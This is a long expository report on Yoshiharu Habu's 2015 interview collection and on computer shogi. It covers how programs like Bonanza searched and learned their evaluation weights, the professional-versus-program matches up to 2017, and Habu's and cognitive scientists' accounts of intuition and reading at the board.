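# Yoshiharu Habu's 羽生善治 闘う頭脳 (2015) on computers, thinking and learning

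## The 2015 collection and how shogi programs worked

*羽生善治 闘う頭脳* (*Habu Yoshiharu: Tatakau Zunō*, roughly "Yoshiharu Habu: a fighting mind") is a Japanese collection of long interviews and dialogues centred on Yoshiharu Habu, a professional player of shogi, or Japanese chess. The Tokyo publisher Bungeishunju released it in March 2015. By then, shogi programs had already begun to beat professionals in public matches.

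Habu held all seven major shogi titles at once in 1996, at the age of 25. In 2017 he completed the set of lifetime titles in all seven, according to the introduction to his dialogue with Sōta Fujii, *対局というコミュニケーション* ("The game as communication"), and by the end of that year he had won 99 major titles. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, an economist's study of game-playing programs, calls him the strongest shogi player in recent history. His record made him the obvious person to ask about the machines entering his field. In June 2012 the Information Processing Society of Japan published Habu's *情報化の時代に* (2012) ("In an age of information") as the opening column of its magazine. Five years later the business federation Keidanren brought him together with a cognitive scientist and an electronics executive to discuss how people and AI should relate, in Anzai,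 Habu and Yamanishi's *Society 5.0の鍵を握るAIと人の関係* (2017), and introduced him as the leading figure in shogi who had faced shogi AI.

The first edition, Bungeishunju's *羽生善治闘う頭脳* (2015), is a "mook", a book in magazine format, with 238 pages and a chronology of Habu's life at the end. The paperback, Habu's *羽生善治闘う頭脳* (2016), came out in March 2016. It has 383 pages, but they are smaller (16 centimetres high against 21), so the higher count may not mean new material. The publisher says the book explores where Habu's powers of thinking, competing, having ideas, character and persistence come from, and that the answers are useful in business too. Neither the text nor a table of contents was available, and the catalogue records do not show which pieces deal with computers, who talked with Habu in them or when they first appeared. This report therefore takes Habu's views from his dated statements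 elsewhere, except where a source attributes them to the collection.

### Why shogi held out longer than chess

Shogi, like chess, is a game in which two players take turns moving pieces and try to trap each other's king. The board is nine squares by nine, and each player starts with twenty pieces of eight kinds. The big difference from chess is that captured pieces change sides. A player who captures a piece keeps it in hand and can later drop it on almost any empty square instead of moving a piece on the board.

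The number of pieces in play therefore falls during a chess game but not during a shogi game. A typical chess position has some 35 legal moves. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the figure for shogi at about 80 to 120, because of the drops. Igami estimates the number of possible positions at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. Chess programmers could also fully solve endings with five or six pieces left and store the answers, but this doesn't help in shogi, where captured pieces return to the board.

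The drop rule also affects how a program must judge a position. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, point out that counting pieces is a less reliable way to tell who is winning in shogi than in chess, especially near the end, when a player may gladly give up a rook to reach the enemy king one turn sooner. Half of the eight kinds of piece move only one square at a time, so their exact placement matters a great deal. A shogi program therefore has to judge positions more finely than a chess program does, and programmers found this the hardest part to supply. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shogi programs were still playing at amateur level. As late as May 2010, the computing society's magazine *情報処理* (2010) reported that they had been very weak for a long time after work on them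 began 35 years earlier, and had only recently become able to beat the top amateurs.

### How a program searched

Early chess programmers tried to copy human players, who pick out a few promising moves by intuition and calculate only those. Hitoshi Matsubara, a researcher on computer shogi, recalls in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋* ("Professionals versus computer shogi") that programs built this way often played badly, because they had too little chess knowledge and often left the right move off the shortlist. A cruder approach, called minimax search, won out. The program looks at every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to some depth. It then scores each final position and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself.

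Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, adopted the method from chess for his shogi program Bonanza. He released it for free in June 2005, and it won the world computer shogi championship the following May. His lecture slides on the program, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search"), explain how much computation the brute-force approach requires. With 80 legal moves at every turn, a search four turns deep has to reach 80 × 80 × 80 × 80 positions, about 41 million. Bonanza examined about 500,000 a second, so this would take well over a minute, and each further turn would multiply the time by 80.

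Pruning makes the search feasible. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves it at least 50 points ahead. It then examines move B and finds that the first reply it tries puts the program 200 points behind. It can drop B without checking the other 79 replies, because the opponent already has a reply that makes B worse than A. Skipping such lines (the "beta cut", part of alpha-beta search) never changes the move chosen. Under good conditions, it reduces the effective number of moves per turn from 80 to the square root of 80, about 8.9, which shrinks the four-turn search from 41 million positions to roughly 6,400.

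Bonanza also used other shortcuts, some of them slightly risky. In one, the program lets a side pass its turn. If that side still stands well enough, the program stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. Another shortcut, used near the end of a line, skips any move that could not raise the score enough to matter even on the most optimistic estimate. The chess version of this shortcut worked poorly in shogi, because so much of a shogi score depends on things other than captured material that the optimistic estimate was nearly always high. Hoki instead started from the position's actual score and added only the most that a single move could change it. In theory, all these methods let the program search 18 turns ahead in one second. By Hoki's own account, it fell short of that in practice, and thinking time grew about threefold with each extra turn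 in the opening and fivefold in the endgame.

If a program stops searching at a fixed depth and the last move in a line takes a pawn with a rook, it counts the pawn gained but not the recapture that loses the rook. To avoid this, Bonanza searched a restricted set of further moves at the end of each line, chiefly captures, promotions and king moves that did not lose material, before scoring the position.

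One position in the slides shows how differently this procedure and human players divide their search among possible moves. Professionals who studied the position concentrated on three moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions and chose one of those three, a pawn move, but only 18 per cent of its search went to that move. About 43 per cent went to a rook move that was not among the professionals' three. One example proves little about playing strength, but it shows that a program could choose a move professionals were considering without using a shortlist like theirs.

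### The evaluation function

Everything in such a search depends on the scores at the ends of the lines. They come from the evaluation function, which in the programs of this period was a long weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature of the position that the program can count or check, such as the number of extra pawns or whether a certain piece stands next to the king. Each w is the weight of the corresponding feature, in points. The version of Bonanza in Hoki's slides had about 10,000 weights. A pawn was worth 106 points, a silver general 428 and a rook 700, and the program then adjusted these values for circumstances. For example, it subtracted 61 points for a rook with the least room to move along its file and added 17 for one with the most.

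The largest corrections concerned the king. When a king stood on one of its usual castling squares, an enemy gold general (a short-range piece worth 527 points) earned the attacker another 450 points on six of the eight squares around the king. On the far edge of the same row, the gold was worth 44 points less than usual. Any club player knows that a gold beside the king is dangerous, but it is hard to put that danger in points for every square and every combination of pieces, and to keep the thousands of values consistent with one another.

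Deep Blue's engineers had done this by hand for 8,150 weights, with grandmasters advising them. Igami reports that the same approach failed in shogi.

### How Bonanza learned its weights

Hoki's profession was controlling chemical reactions, which involves finding the input that makes a physical system behave as desired. He treated his program the same way. The search was the system, the weights were the inputs, and the desired behaviour was to play the moves that professionals had played in recorded games.

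To do this he needed a number that says how far the program is from that goal. In its simplest form it is a count. Take every position in the game records, and in each one compare the move that the expert played with every other legal move. Whenever the program scores another move as high as the expert's or higher, add one penalty point. Hoki and Kaneko write this, in slightly different symbols, as

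J(w) = Σ (over positions) Σ (over other moves m) H( score of m − score of expert's move )

where H is 1 if the difference in brackets is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. The scores depend on the weights w, and learning means finding weights that make J small.

A made-up position with two legal moves shows how this works. Move A, which the expert played, brings a gold next to the player's own king, while move B wins a pawn. The weights are 100 for an extra pawn and 40 for a gold beside one's own king, and everything else is equal. The program therefore gives A 40 points and B 100. The difference, 100 − 40 = 60, is positive, so the penalty is 1. If the weight for the gold rises from 40 to 120, the difference becomes 100 − 120 = −20 and the penalty disappears. The program has now "learned", without anyone stating it in words, that safety is worth more than a pawn in this position.

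However, the plain count doesn't register partial improvement. If the weight rises from 40 to only 60, B still scores higher and the penalty stays at 1. Hoki therefore replaced the abrupt step with a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that the penalty shows whether even a small change in weight is an improvement. With the curve 1/(1 + e^(−x/50)), where x is the difference in scores, the penalty in the example is 0.77 at a weight of 40, 0.69 at 60, and 0.40 at 120.

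Programmers had to judge how steep to make the curve. If it is too steep, it behaves like the step again. If it is too gentle, the program can lower its penalty without changing its play, by giving lower scores to moves it already rejects.

In a real run, the weight for the gold appears in a vast number of positions, and in many of them the expert did take the pawn. Raising the weight improves the results in some positions and worsens them in others, so the program adjusts the weights to find the best compromise across all of them. It searches every position briefly with the current weights, works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the total penalty, and changes each one by a small fixed step. It then searches again, because the new weights can change which replies look best. The scores in the formula come from these short searches, so a move that looks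 good only until the opponent recaptures does not count as good.

Hoki held the sum of the piece values fixed, because otherwise the procedure could reach useless solutions such as setting every weight to zero. He also penalized large weights to keep the program from fitting chance patterns in the game records.

His original paper, *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), describes a run with about 60,000 games and more than 10,000 weights. Half of the games were professional, and the other half came from an online club and mostly supplied positions that professionals seldom reach, in which a king has entered the enemy camp. According to Igami, Bonanza later had 50 million weights, most of them for the relative positions of three pieces including at least one king, and learned them from 50,000 professional games. At about 100 moves a game, that is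 some five million examples, fewer than the number of weights, so the safeguards mattered more.

The method rests on the assumption that a program plays better the more often it agrees with experts. The evidence from those years favours this assumption, although a program that searches millions of positions might do best by judging them quite differently. Hoki and Kaneko found that lowering the penalty raised playing strength, and Igami relates that Hoki gave up the online games after finding that amateur records made Bonanza weaker. Other programmers had used machine learning in shogi a little earlier, but Hoki was the first to set a whole evaluation function in this way, and he published his source code. Most later programs copied his method, which shogi programmers named the "Bonanza method". Kaneko and Yamaguchi's *将棋の棋譜を利用した大規模な評価関数の学習* (2010) ("Large-scale learning of evaluation functions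 from shogi game records") reports success with the same kind of learning on more than a million features.

The programs that professionals faced when the collection appeared had thus learned much of how they evaluated positions from professionals' own games. Igami describes Bonanza as an empirical model of professional shogi players. This dependence was already weakening. From 2014, Issei Yamamoto had his program Ponanza, a successor named in Bonanza's honour, play against itself to look for stronger weights than human game records could provide. In a 2017 book with the broadcaster NHK, which Igami cites, Habu said that he did not understand some of the programs' evaluation functions.

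## What it means for a machine to surpass professionals

When people said in the 2010s that shogi programs had surpassed professionals, they could mean at least four things. The weakest claim is that a program has beaten a professional in a game. A bigger claim is that it has beaten the reigning champion. A third is that it is stronger than the best players, which means that it would win more than it lost against them over many games, not just that it has won a particular one. The most demanding claim is that it plays perfectly, so that no opponent could improve on its moves.

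A program can beat a champion in a match without being the stronger player, as Deep Blue may have done against Kasparov at chess in 1997. The two were level after five games, with one win each and three draws, and Kasparov lost the match through a serious mistake early in the sixth. Matsubara, who worked on shogi programs for decades, thinks Kasparov was probably still the better player.

None of the four claims applies beyond the game. Akinori Kubo (2016) of Hitotsubashi University, in *揺れ動くアナロジー* ("Shifting analogies"), points out that whether machines have surpassed human intelligence depends on which ability one compares. Pocket calculators, for example, surpassed people at addition long ago.

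### What Habu expected

In 1996, when programs had only just reached the level of a ranked amateur, Habu was asked when a computer would beat him. He answered 2015, according to Takenobu Takizawa and Reijer Grimbergen's 2001 review of computer shogi. As they report it, the question was about his own defeat, and he held all seven titles at the time, so he was in effect predicting when a computer would beat the champion.

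Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryūō title and had beaten Bonanza in a close game in March 2007, reportedly said in 2008 that he expected to keep beating software for another ten years. By 2012 he put the programs at the level of fourth dan, the lowest professional rank. After a program first beat a women's professional in 2010, Matsubara wrote that he expected programs to reach the level of the top professionals by 2015, the year Habu had picked.

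Closer to the collection's publication, Habu commented on the Denōsen games of spring 2014, in which programs beat four of five professionals. He told the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that the machines had seemed to him "extraordinarily strong". He was judging the quality of their play, which he stopped well short of calling perfect, and the remark does not show whether he thought he would lose to them.

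### The first wins

The Information Processing Society of Japan had hoped to test a computer against Habu himself. Matsubara recalls that, for its fiftieth anniversary in 2010, the society planned matches against a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn, and a top professional in 2010, preferably Habu, who was then Meijin. The likely sponsor pulled out, the financial crisis of 2008 deterred others, and only the first match took place, on 11 October 2010.

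The program, Akara 2010, played Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading player among the women's professionals, who have their own ranks. Akara combined four existing programs running on more than a hundred computers. Each program proposed a move after about two minutes. If the moves differed, the programs searched again, for up to eight minutes in all, and then voted. The vote of Gekisashi, the reigning computer champion, counted three points and the others two each, so two of the others that agreed could outvote it. Each side had three hours, then one minute a move. Shimizu used up her time in a difficult middle game, made a mistake in the endgame and lost in 86 moves.

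Many people thought it unfair to set a hundred computers against one woman. Others, to Matsubara's surprise, objected that four programs had ganged up on a single player. The preparation was more even than in Deep Blue's match. The organizers gave Shimizu the four programs to practise against, while they studied her past games and picked an opening that would lead to sharp fighting and avoid the slow manoeuvring that programs handled badly.

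The game settled the weakest of the four claims only for women's professionals, and it gave little evidence about average strength. Matsubara told reporters that Akara had a 95 per cent chance of winning, but privately thought it was about 75. An evenly matched program would win a single game half the time, so one win hardly distinguishes it from a program with a 75 per cent chance. Watanabe thought Shimizu had had plenty of chances to win.

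The Denōsen series supplied more games. Takizawa (2020), in *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史(6)* ("The history of the World Computer Shogi Championship (6)"), lists the results and the thinking time on each side:

| Year | Professionals | Professionals' wins | Programs' wins | Draws | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga (retired) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2013 | five players | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
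| 2014 | five players | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2015 | five players | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Satō, Meijin | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Yonenaga, a former Meijin and the president of the Japan Shogi Association, tried to exploit a known weakness. Bonanza's developer had told him that programs built on Bonanza behaved strangely after certain odd early king moves, and he tried one in many practice games. The move worked for a while, but he lost. His fellow professional Kazuki Kimura, in a lecture of January 2018, *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), recalled that professionals still could not tell from the game how strong programs had become, because Yonenaga had long been retired and his opening was so peculiar.

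The 2013 match removed that doubt. In the second game, Ponanza beat Shin'ichi Satō, an active professional. In the last game, GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, who was ranked second in class A, the top division of the professional league. According to the computing society's magazine *情報処理* (September 2013), this was a program's first win over a class A player, and GPS Shogi ran on about 700 computers. The next year, the rules limited each program to a single six-core processor and the programs did even better, so they evidently did not need hardware on the scale of 2013 to beat professionals.

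Two rematches show that a single result may or may not predict the next one. On 31 December 2013, Kōhei Funae beat the same version of the program Tsutsukana that had defeated him in April. Tatsuya Sugai, who had lost to the program Shueso in March 2014, played it again that July with eight hours for each side and lost again after almost twenty hours.

Some professionals attributed the programs' strength to their lack of fear and fatigue. Kōru Abe, the only professional to win in 2013, said that people shy away from lines that might turn out badly, while a computer reads them properly and plays them, and never tires or gives up. Tetsurō Itodani, who held the Ryūō title, applied the same idea to the "bear in the hole", a favourite defence of professionals that buries the king in a corner behind its generals. It takes many moves to build but frees the player from worry, which is an advantage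 against a human opponent. A program doesn't worry anyway, so against one the professional has only used up moves. In 2014 Shin'ya Satō lost with this defence to the program Yaneuraō, which used a formation that most professionals had abandoned as inferior against the bear in the hole. Kubo cautions that fearlessness is a human quality that professionals read into software with no such function, and that sensing danger early is part of what makes a professional strong.

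### The match of spring 2015

The 2015 match began on 14 March, the same month the collection came out, and ended on 11 April. This time the professionals won 3–2, which on a simple reading meant that people had retaken the lead. Shintarō Saitō beat Apery, Takuya Nagase beat Selene and Chikara Akutsu beat AWAKE, while the programs Yaneuraō and Ponanza won the other two games.

The conditions make that reading doubtful. Each program was again limited to a single processor. The professionals could practise against their opponents for about five months, during which the developers could not change the programs. A professional could therefore look for positions the program misjudged, check that it repeated the mistake, and steer the real game there. A human opponent would notice the weakness after one or two losses and fix it.

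A professional's win still counts if it comes from exploiting a flaw in the program. Finding the flaw takes skill, professionals also study their human opponents, and Akara's team had studied Shimizu. Such a win shows that the program does not play perfectly, but it is weak evidence of the program's average strength, because the professional has picked one of its worst positions. A better test of who is stronger would be many games from varied openings, or games against a program that its developers could correct between games. Knowing of a weakness was also not always enough to win, as Yonenaga's defeat showed.

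Five games is also a small sample. If the programs had a 70 per cent chance of winning each game, the professionals would still win at least three out of five about one time in six. So the 3–2 result is compatible with the programs being clearly stronger, even if no professional had found a weakness in them.

The five programs were not equally good, either. Ponanza won its game in 2015, as it had in both earlier years, and then won all four games in 2016 and 2017. If it had been evenly matched with its opponents, its chance of winning all seven games would have been 1 in 128. This is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because people single out Ponanza knowing how well it did. Kimura later thought it might be fair to say that Ponanza had surpassed the professionals early on, though he had not wanted to admit it at the time.

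### A declaration without Habu

In November 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan announced that it was ending its project to beat a top professional because the project had in effect reached its goal. Matsubara (2015), who chaired the project's committee, wrote the statement, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* ("Declaration of the end of the computer shogi project"). He wrote that programs had caught up with the top professionals, meaning that they would probably come out ahead over a large number of games, though not necessarily win every one.

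He also acknowledged the obvious objection that no top professional had faced a program since the project began. By a top professional he meant someone who had held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryūō, over a number of years. Watanabe's win over Bonanza in 2007 came before the project. Habu was the most conspicuous absentee. Yamashita (2014), in *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析* ("Ratings and game-record analysis of shogi Meijin"), calculated two kinds of rating from game results, and both ranked Habu as the strongest player of the previous twenty years.

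The declaration relies on an analysis by Yoshiyuki Kotani as evidence that programs had caught up with the top professionals as of February 2015. But Kotani's article appeared in August 2014, so the date must have been a projection from earlier results.

The match results alone were not enough to support the claim. From 2012 to 2015 the programs won ten Denōsen games, lost five and drew one. If both sides had been equally strong, the programs would have won ten or more of the fifteen decisive games about 15 per cent of the time, so luck is a possible explanation. The sample also leaves out the players whom the declaration is about.

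Players who had never met could also be compared by using programs to analyse their moves. Yamashita ran 6,500 games by professionals and amateurs through Bonanza and another program, and found that about twenty games were enough to estimate a player's strength from the moves alone. By this measure Habu was some 230 rating points stronger than Yasuharu Ōyama, the dominant Meijin of an earlier generation, which would give Habu an expected score of about 79% against him. The method could in principle rate Habu without his playing a match. Its weakness is that it judges players by a program's evaluations, so when the program misjudges a position, a player who sees further loses marks.

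Informed observers in those months disagreed widely about how strong the programs were. Takizawa wrote in October 2015, in an earlier part of his championship history, that the best programs and the best people were equally strong. In 2014 Kimura heard Hiroyuki Iida, a professional who had left the game for AI research, say that a program could beat the professionals of the day even if it started without its rook. Kimura could not make sense of this, since he thought the two sides were about even. In 2005 he had played a program, giving it a bishop handicap, and had come away sure that he would win the next time.

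The declaration was therefore a reasonable estimate of who would win over many games, but it could not show that a program had beaten the champion. For the same reason, no game ever tested Habu's forecast as he stated it.

### The champions lose

In Go, the gap closed much faster than experts expected. In spring 2015 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) advertised a public game, set for 31 May, between the Go program Zen and a professional. On its poster, the society wrote that shogi programs were already level with professionals, but that Go was far harder for computers and the best programs had only reached the fifth or sixth amateur dan. Just over nine months after that date, on 9 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won the first game of its match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. It won the match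 4–1. The paperback of Habu's collection came out the same month. A chapter from the medical publisher Chūgai Igakusha, *囲碁の世界チャンピオンが人工知能に負けた日* ("The day the world Go champion lost to AI"), describes how confident Lee was beforehand and how most of the public probably was too.

The shogi program Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō, the reigning Meijin (champion), on 1 April 2017 and again on 20 May. A week later, AlphaGo completed a 3–0 win over Ke Jie of China, then regarded as the world's best Go player.

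Time pressure does not explain the Meijin's defeat. Kimura says the organizers settled on five hours, followed by one minute a move, because they thought three hours too short for a human player and six too tiring. He thinks this let a professional play at full strength. A year earlier Yamasaki, who had qualified by winning a tournament of professionals, had lost twice to Ponanza with eight hours on each side, spread over two days. Kimura called the result bitter but said that professionals had to accept it, and he doubted that anyone would challenge a program again. He still worried that newspapers and other sponsors might lose interest in titles that no longer belonged to the strongest player.

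Contests among programs soon showed that surpassing professionals did not mean playing perfectly. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned shogi only by playing against itself, had won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, that year's world computer champion, losing 8 and drawing 2. A hundred games is a far better sample than five, and the margin is much too large to be luck. The result shows that even the best program of its year had a lot of room for improvement.

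Ratings on Floodgate, a server where programs play each other continuously, also suggest that the leading program of 2015 did not play perfectly. The highest rating rose from 3626 in May 2015 to 4238 in May 2018. On the usual scale, a player with that lead would score about 97 points in 100 games. Part of the gain may come from faster computers, but no later program could regularly beat a perfect player both when moving first and when moving second.

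The public matches ended with the Meijin's defeat, so the size of the gap since then has to be inferred. Takizawa called the two sides equal in 2015 but wrote in 2020 that the top programs were stronger than the top human players, and programs have kept improving. In 2025 and 2026, nobody seriously disputes that programs are stronger over many games. In *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and frontier of shogi AI"), Shiba and Noda, two developers of championship-winning programs, describe how professional organizations and newspapers use such software in their broadcasts to show viewers who is ahead.

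Kimura has worked both before and after that change. As a commentator in the early years, he hated being told on air that his judgment differed from the software's. After the Meijin lost, he says, people came to see it as normal for a professional to be wrong, and many viewers said they would rather hear what the commentator thought.

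## How Habu describes thinking at the board

Habu explained how a player arrives at a move in a short talk at TEDxTokyo (the transcript is undated). He began with reading (*yomi*), by which he means predicting how play will develop and simulating it move by move. The basic unit is "three-move reading": I do this, the opponent replies, and then I do that. A player normally reads at least two options this way and compares them.

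Habu thinks people go wrong in predicting the reply in the middle. His example is a seller who cuts the price, expecting to please the buyer and close the deal, but the buyer may care more about guaranteed quality or a long relationship. The seller has imagined being in the buyer's place but kept the seller's own values, and after that mistake even reading hundreds of moves further is nearly worthless. Waseda University's *Lecture on tactics by professional shogi player and chess master* (2015) records that he made the same point to about 300 people that October, seven months after the collection came out.

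Reading ahead can't settle most positions on its own, because the possible moves multiply too fast. Habu therefore also looks at the position "from above". Shogi players usually call this *taikyokukan*, or overall judgment. He can look back at how the position arose and ask where that path leads, or take the position as it stands and ask what general plan suits it. Either way he gets a rough direction and avoids useless work. He compares this to a map that shows the lecture hall is somewhere near Shibuya station. A visitor still has to walk there and find the lift, and a player still has to back up the rough impression with step-by-step reading.

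In the talk Habu does not separate intuition (*chokkan*) from this view from above. He was more specific in the 2017 Keidanren discussion, saying that shogi players improve by refining their sense of whether a formation is good or bad at a glance. In 2006 he told the student newspaper Gakusei Shinbun (*Yoshiharu Habu*) that he hoped to be able to find the right answer without thinking much in his forties and fifties. In practice, intuition gives the player a shortlist of moves to read.

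### An invented position

Suppose a player has a rook in hand and about 80 legal moves, and the opponent is several moves from finishing a bear-in-the-hole castle. Three moves come to mind: dropping the rook into the enemy camp, adding a gold to the player's own castle, and pushing an edge pawn. So far the player has used only intuition and hasn't considered the other moves.

The player now reads the three moves. The pawn push loses a piece by force, so the player rejects it. The gold move is safe, and the opponent keeps building. The rook drop starts a race between two attacks, and after nine moves the player can't tell which will succeed first.

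The player has ruled out one of three candidates by reading and must use overall judgment to choose between the other two. The opponent's castle improves with every quiet move, while the player's is nearly complete. The safe gold move therefore leads to what Habu calls *jirihin*, a slow loss with no real chance of winning. He says that a player who sees this coming can choose another option, here dropping the rook, even if it carries more risk.

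A student at Waseda asked whether to trust logic or intuition when unsure of the next move. Habu answered that he could call neither correct, because nobody can find out whether the other choices would have worked. He advised choosing the option one likes, so as not to regret it. This advice fits most of life better than it fits shogi, because after a game players can use a strong program to examine the moves they rejected.

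Both of the quick abilities have known weaknesses. In his 2012 column for the computing society, Habu wrote that many shogi positions look alike but are completely different because one pawn is on another square, and that they often confuse his memory. A player who recognizes a formation at a glance may mistake it for another. Overall judgment can fail when the player doesn't know how the position arose. In a magazine message of April 2026, Habu described professionals who prepare with AI and then meet an unexpected move. He compared this to being dropped off by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there, whereas earlier players had walked up step by step and knew where they were.

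### The arithmetic of selection

With 80 legal moves at every turn, the number of sequences ten moves long is

80¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁹

If intuition leaves three candidates at every turn, for both sides, it is

3¹⁰ = 59,049

At 500,000 positions a second, Bonanza would take about 680,000 years to check where each sequence ends in the first case, and about an eighth of a second in the second case.

Habu gives no such figures in the TEDxTokyo talk and says only that the branches grow exponentially. In 2017 he cited 10²²⁰ as the number of possibilities in shogi, a figure that also appears in Hoki's slides. Having 80 choices at each of 115 turns would produce roughly that number, so it describes whole games and is far larger than the number of possible positions. Habu concluded from it that nobody could ever solve shogi by eliminating the options one at a time.

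Even 59,049 sequences are too many for a person to read. At one second each, they would take more than 16 hours, twice the time Yamasaki had for a whole game against Ponanza. Two candidates a turn would give 1,024 sequences, which would take about 17 minutes. A player who reads ten moves ahead must therefore follow only one obvious reply at many turns, or abandon most lines early because the position already looks good or bad enough to stop reading.

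Shortlisting moves saves effort, but it can leave out the best move. Suppose the shortlist includes the best move 95 per cent of the time, independently at each turn. The chance that a ten-move line of best play survives the selection is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The harm is smaller in practice, because the player makes a new shortlist after each move and can correct omissions deeper in the line. But if the best move is missing from the current shortlist, reading further ahead won't recover it. The early chess programs that copied human selection failed in this way.

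### How far to trust the account

Habu can only partly observe the thinking he describes. He acknowledged in 2017 that people can't really see what they are thinking and how they choose as long as only people are involved, and that comparison with AI makes this much clearer. His answers also depend on the question. When the student newspaper asked what he thinks about during a game, he said that he thinks about nothing, so that emotions don't build up. Taken literally, this contradicts everything he said about reading, but he was probably talking about his state of mind.

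Yūichirō Anzai, the cognitive scientist in the Keidanren discussion, distinguished people from AI differently. He argued that people think in language and can therefore explain their choices, while a shogi program can't explain its moves. That may hold for reading, which a player can recite move by move. It is much less convincing for intuition, since the player already has a shortlist of moves before putting anything into words.

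Experiments with many players provide a check on Habu's description. In *Cognitive Science Approach to Shogi Playing Processes (1)*, Ito, Matsubara and Grimbergen (2002) repeated a classic chess experiment with shogi players, who memorized positions with and without a time limit. Stronger players remembered more, apparently because they stored larger groups of pieces as single units, or "chunks". In *A Cognitive Science Approach to Shogi Playing Processes (2)* (2004), the same researchers tracked players' eyes while they chose a move and thought aloud. Experts understood the position fastest, looked at the smallest part of the board, considered few moves and looked furthest ahead. Club players considered many moves and took longer.

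This fits Habu's description well, although beginners also considered only a few moves. The expert's advantage therefore lies in considering the right ones. The researchers also inferred that experts store sequences of moves as chunks, as well as patterns of pieces. If so, intuition and reading overlap, because a professional who "reads" a familiar exchange of five moves may be recalling it whole.

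For *Changes in Cognitive Processes upon Learning Mini-Shogi* (2012), Ito, Takano and colleagues asked 19 students to practise shogi on a five-by-five board for at least an hour a day over three months. Six students gave usable recordings of their speech and eye movements. The three best of these became faster at recognizing positions (21 seconds on average, down from 32) and deciding (89 seconds, down from 137), but they did not look any further ahead.

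At the start, the students' scores on problems they saw for two seconds had no clear relation to their scores on problems they could think about freely. By the end, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.82). Ito and colleagues suggest that intuitive and careful thinking influence each other. With so few students, it could equally be that those who learned more got better at both.

The research institute RIKEN looked for the difference in professionals' brains by giving players either one second to study a position, too short for much conscious reading, or eight. *The Neural Basis of Intuitive Best Next-Move Generation in Board Game Experts* (2011) reports patterns of brain activity in professionals that amateurs did not show. Ito and colleagues relate that these included activity in part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. This supports the idea that professionals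 do something amateurs don't when they first see a position, but it doesn't show how they pick the move.

According to RIKEN Brain Science Institute's *The Connections between Shogi and Brain Science*, researchers study shogi players partly because the players can say afterwards which moves they considered, and other professionals can verify their accounts. Those professionals can judge whether a reported line makes sense, but they can't tell whether the player thought of it before choosing the move or worked it out afterwards.

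### Do people and programs reach good moves by different routes?

Matsubara compares people and programs to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but on different principles. Both people and programs can find good moves, but people discard most legal moves without examining them, while programs examine far more.

The claim about people holds for the moves that players report. It is harder to establish that they discard the rest without considering them, because a player might weigh and reject many moves in the first second without noticing. The experts' narrow eye movements are some evidence against that possibility, though people also take in squares they aren't looking at directly.

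The claim about programs was true of those that professionals faced in 2015, even though they used pruning. For a ten-move search, alpha-beta pruning under good conditions cuts 80¹⁰ sequences to about 80⁵, or 3.3 billion. That is still about 55,000 times as many as a person would examine by considering three candidates a turn. Alpha-beta search also has to find a refutation before it discards a move, whereas a person drops most moves without looking for a reply and occasionally discards the best one. Bonanza's riskier shortcuts were closer to what people do.

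That generation of programs relied on heavy search, but AlphaZero needed far less. When it beat Elmo in 2017, it examined about 40,000 positions a second against Elmo's 35 million. Its neural network directed the search towards promising moves, which is much closer to choosing a shortlist by intuition.

The conclusion is weaker than the two claims behind it because it treats a difference in search as a difference in the whole process. Bonanza's weights included some of what professionals recognize as good shape, learned from their games. Habu himself described the programs of 2017 in terms close to overall judgment. He said the key is to evaluate each position correctly, and that holding many pieces is good early in the game but attacking quickly matters more near the end. He thought programs had become very refined at this.

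The comparison between the bird and the aeroplane has a fair defence, because imitating someone's choices doesn't require imitating the thinking behind them, and a sum of thousands of weights is a strange model of a glance. The moves also still differ. In *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, Fujita and Takeuchi (2024) compared how often people and programs play moves with certain features and how much those moves lose on average, and found differences in several features. Sugimura, who develops the program Suishō, writes in *The Present as Depicted by Shogi AI* that professionals notice hidden brilliant moves that a program can't find without calculation. For 2015, the argument is therefore right about search but overstated about judgment.

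The two kinds of thinking can also work together in either order. In *Cooperative Problem Solving with Computer in Playing Advanced Shogi*, Ito and Kawaguchi (2014) watched experts play with a program's help. Some let the program choose a move and checked it themselves, while others chose the move and had the program calculate the consequences.

### Fear, habit and a sense of beauty

If people select moves by feeling, whatever shapes the feeling also determines what they miss. Habu says little about fear itself, but in the TEDxTokyo talk he describes something close to it, a tendency to be too hopeful about the options we didn't take and too gloomy about what hasn't happened yet. He grants that some gloom helps in managing risk, but most rejected options deserved rejection and not every worry comes true, so he recommends checking these feelings calmly by reading and by looking from above.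 In the invented position, a frightened player would choose the gold move, which looks safe but slowly loses.

In "The game as communication", Habu told Fujii in January 2022 that experience had made him stronger in some respects and weaker in others. In 2017 he gave an example of habit affecting a whole profession. Programs play each other at up to a game a second. Most of the games mean nothing to a human reader, but a few contain striking ideas, some of which turn out to be standard openings from 50 or 100 years ago. Players had dismissed these openings as bad, but analysis with software showed that they were not so bad.

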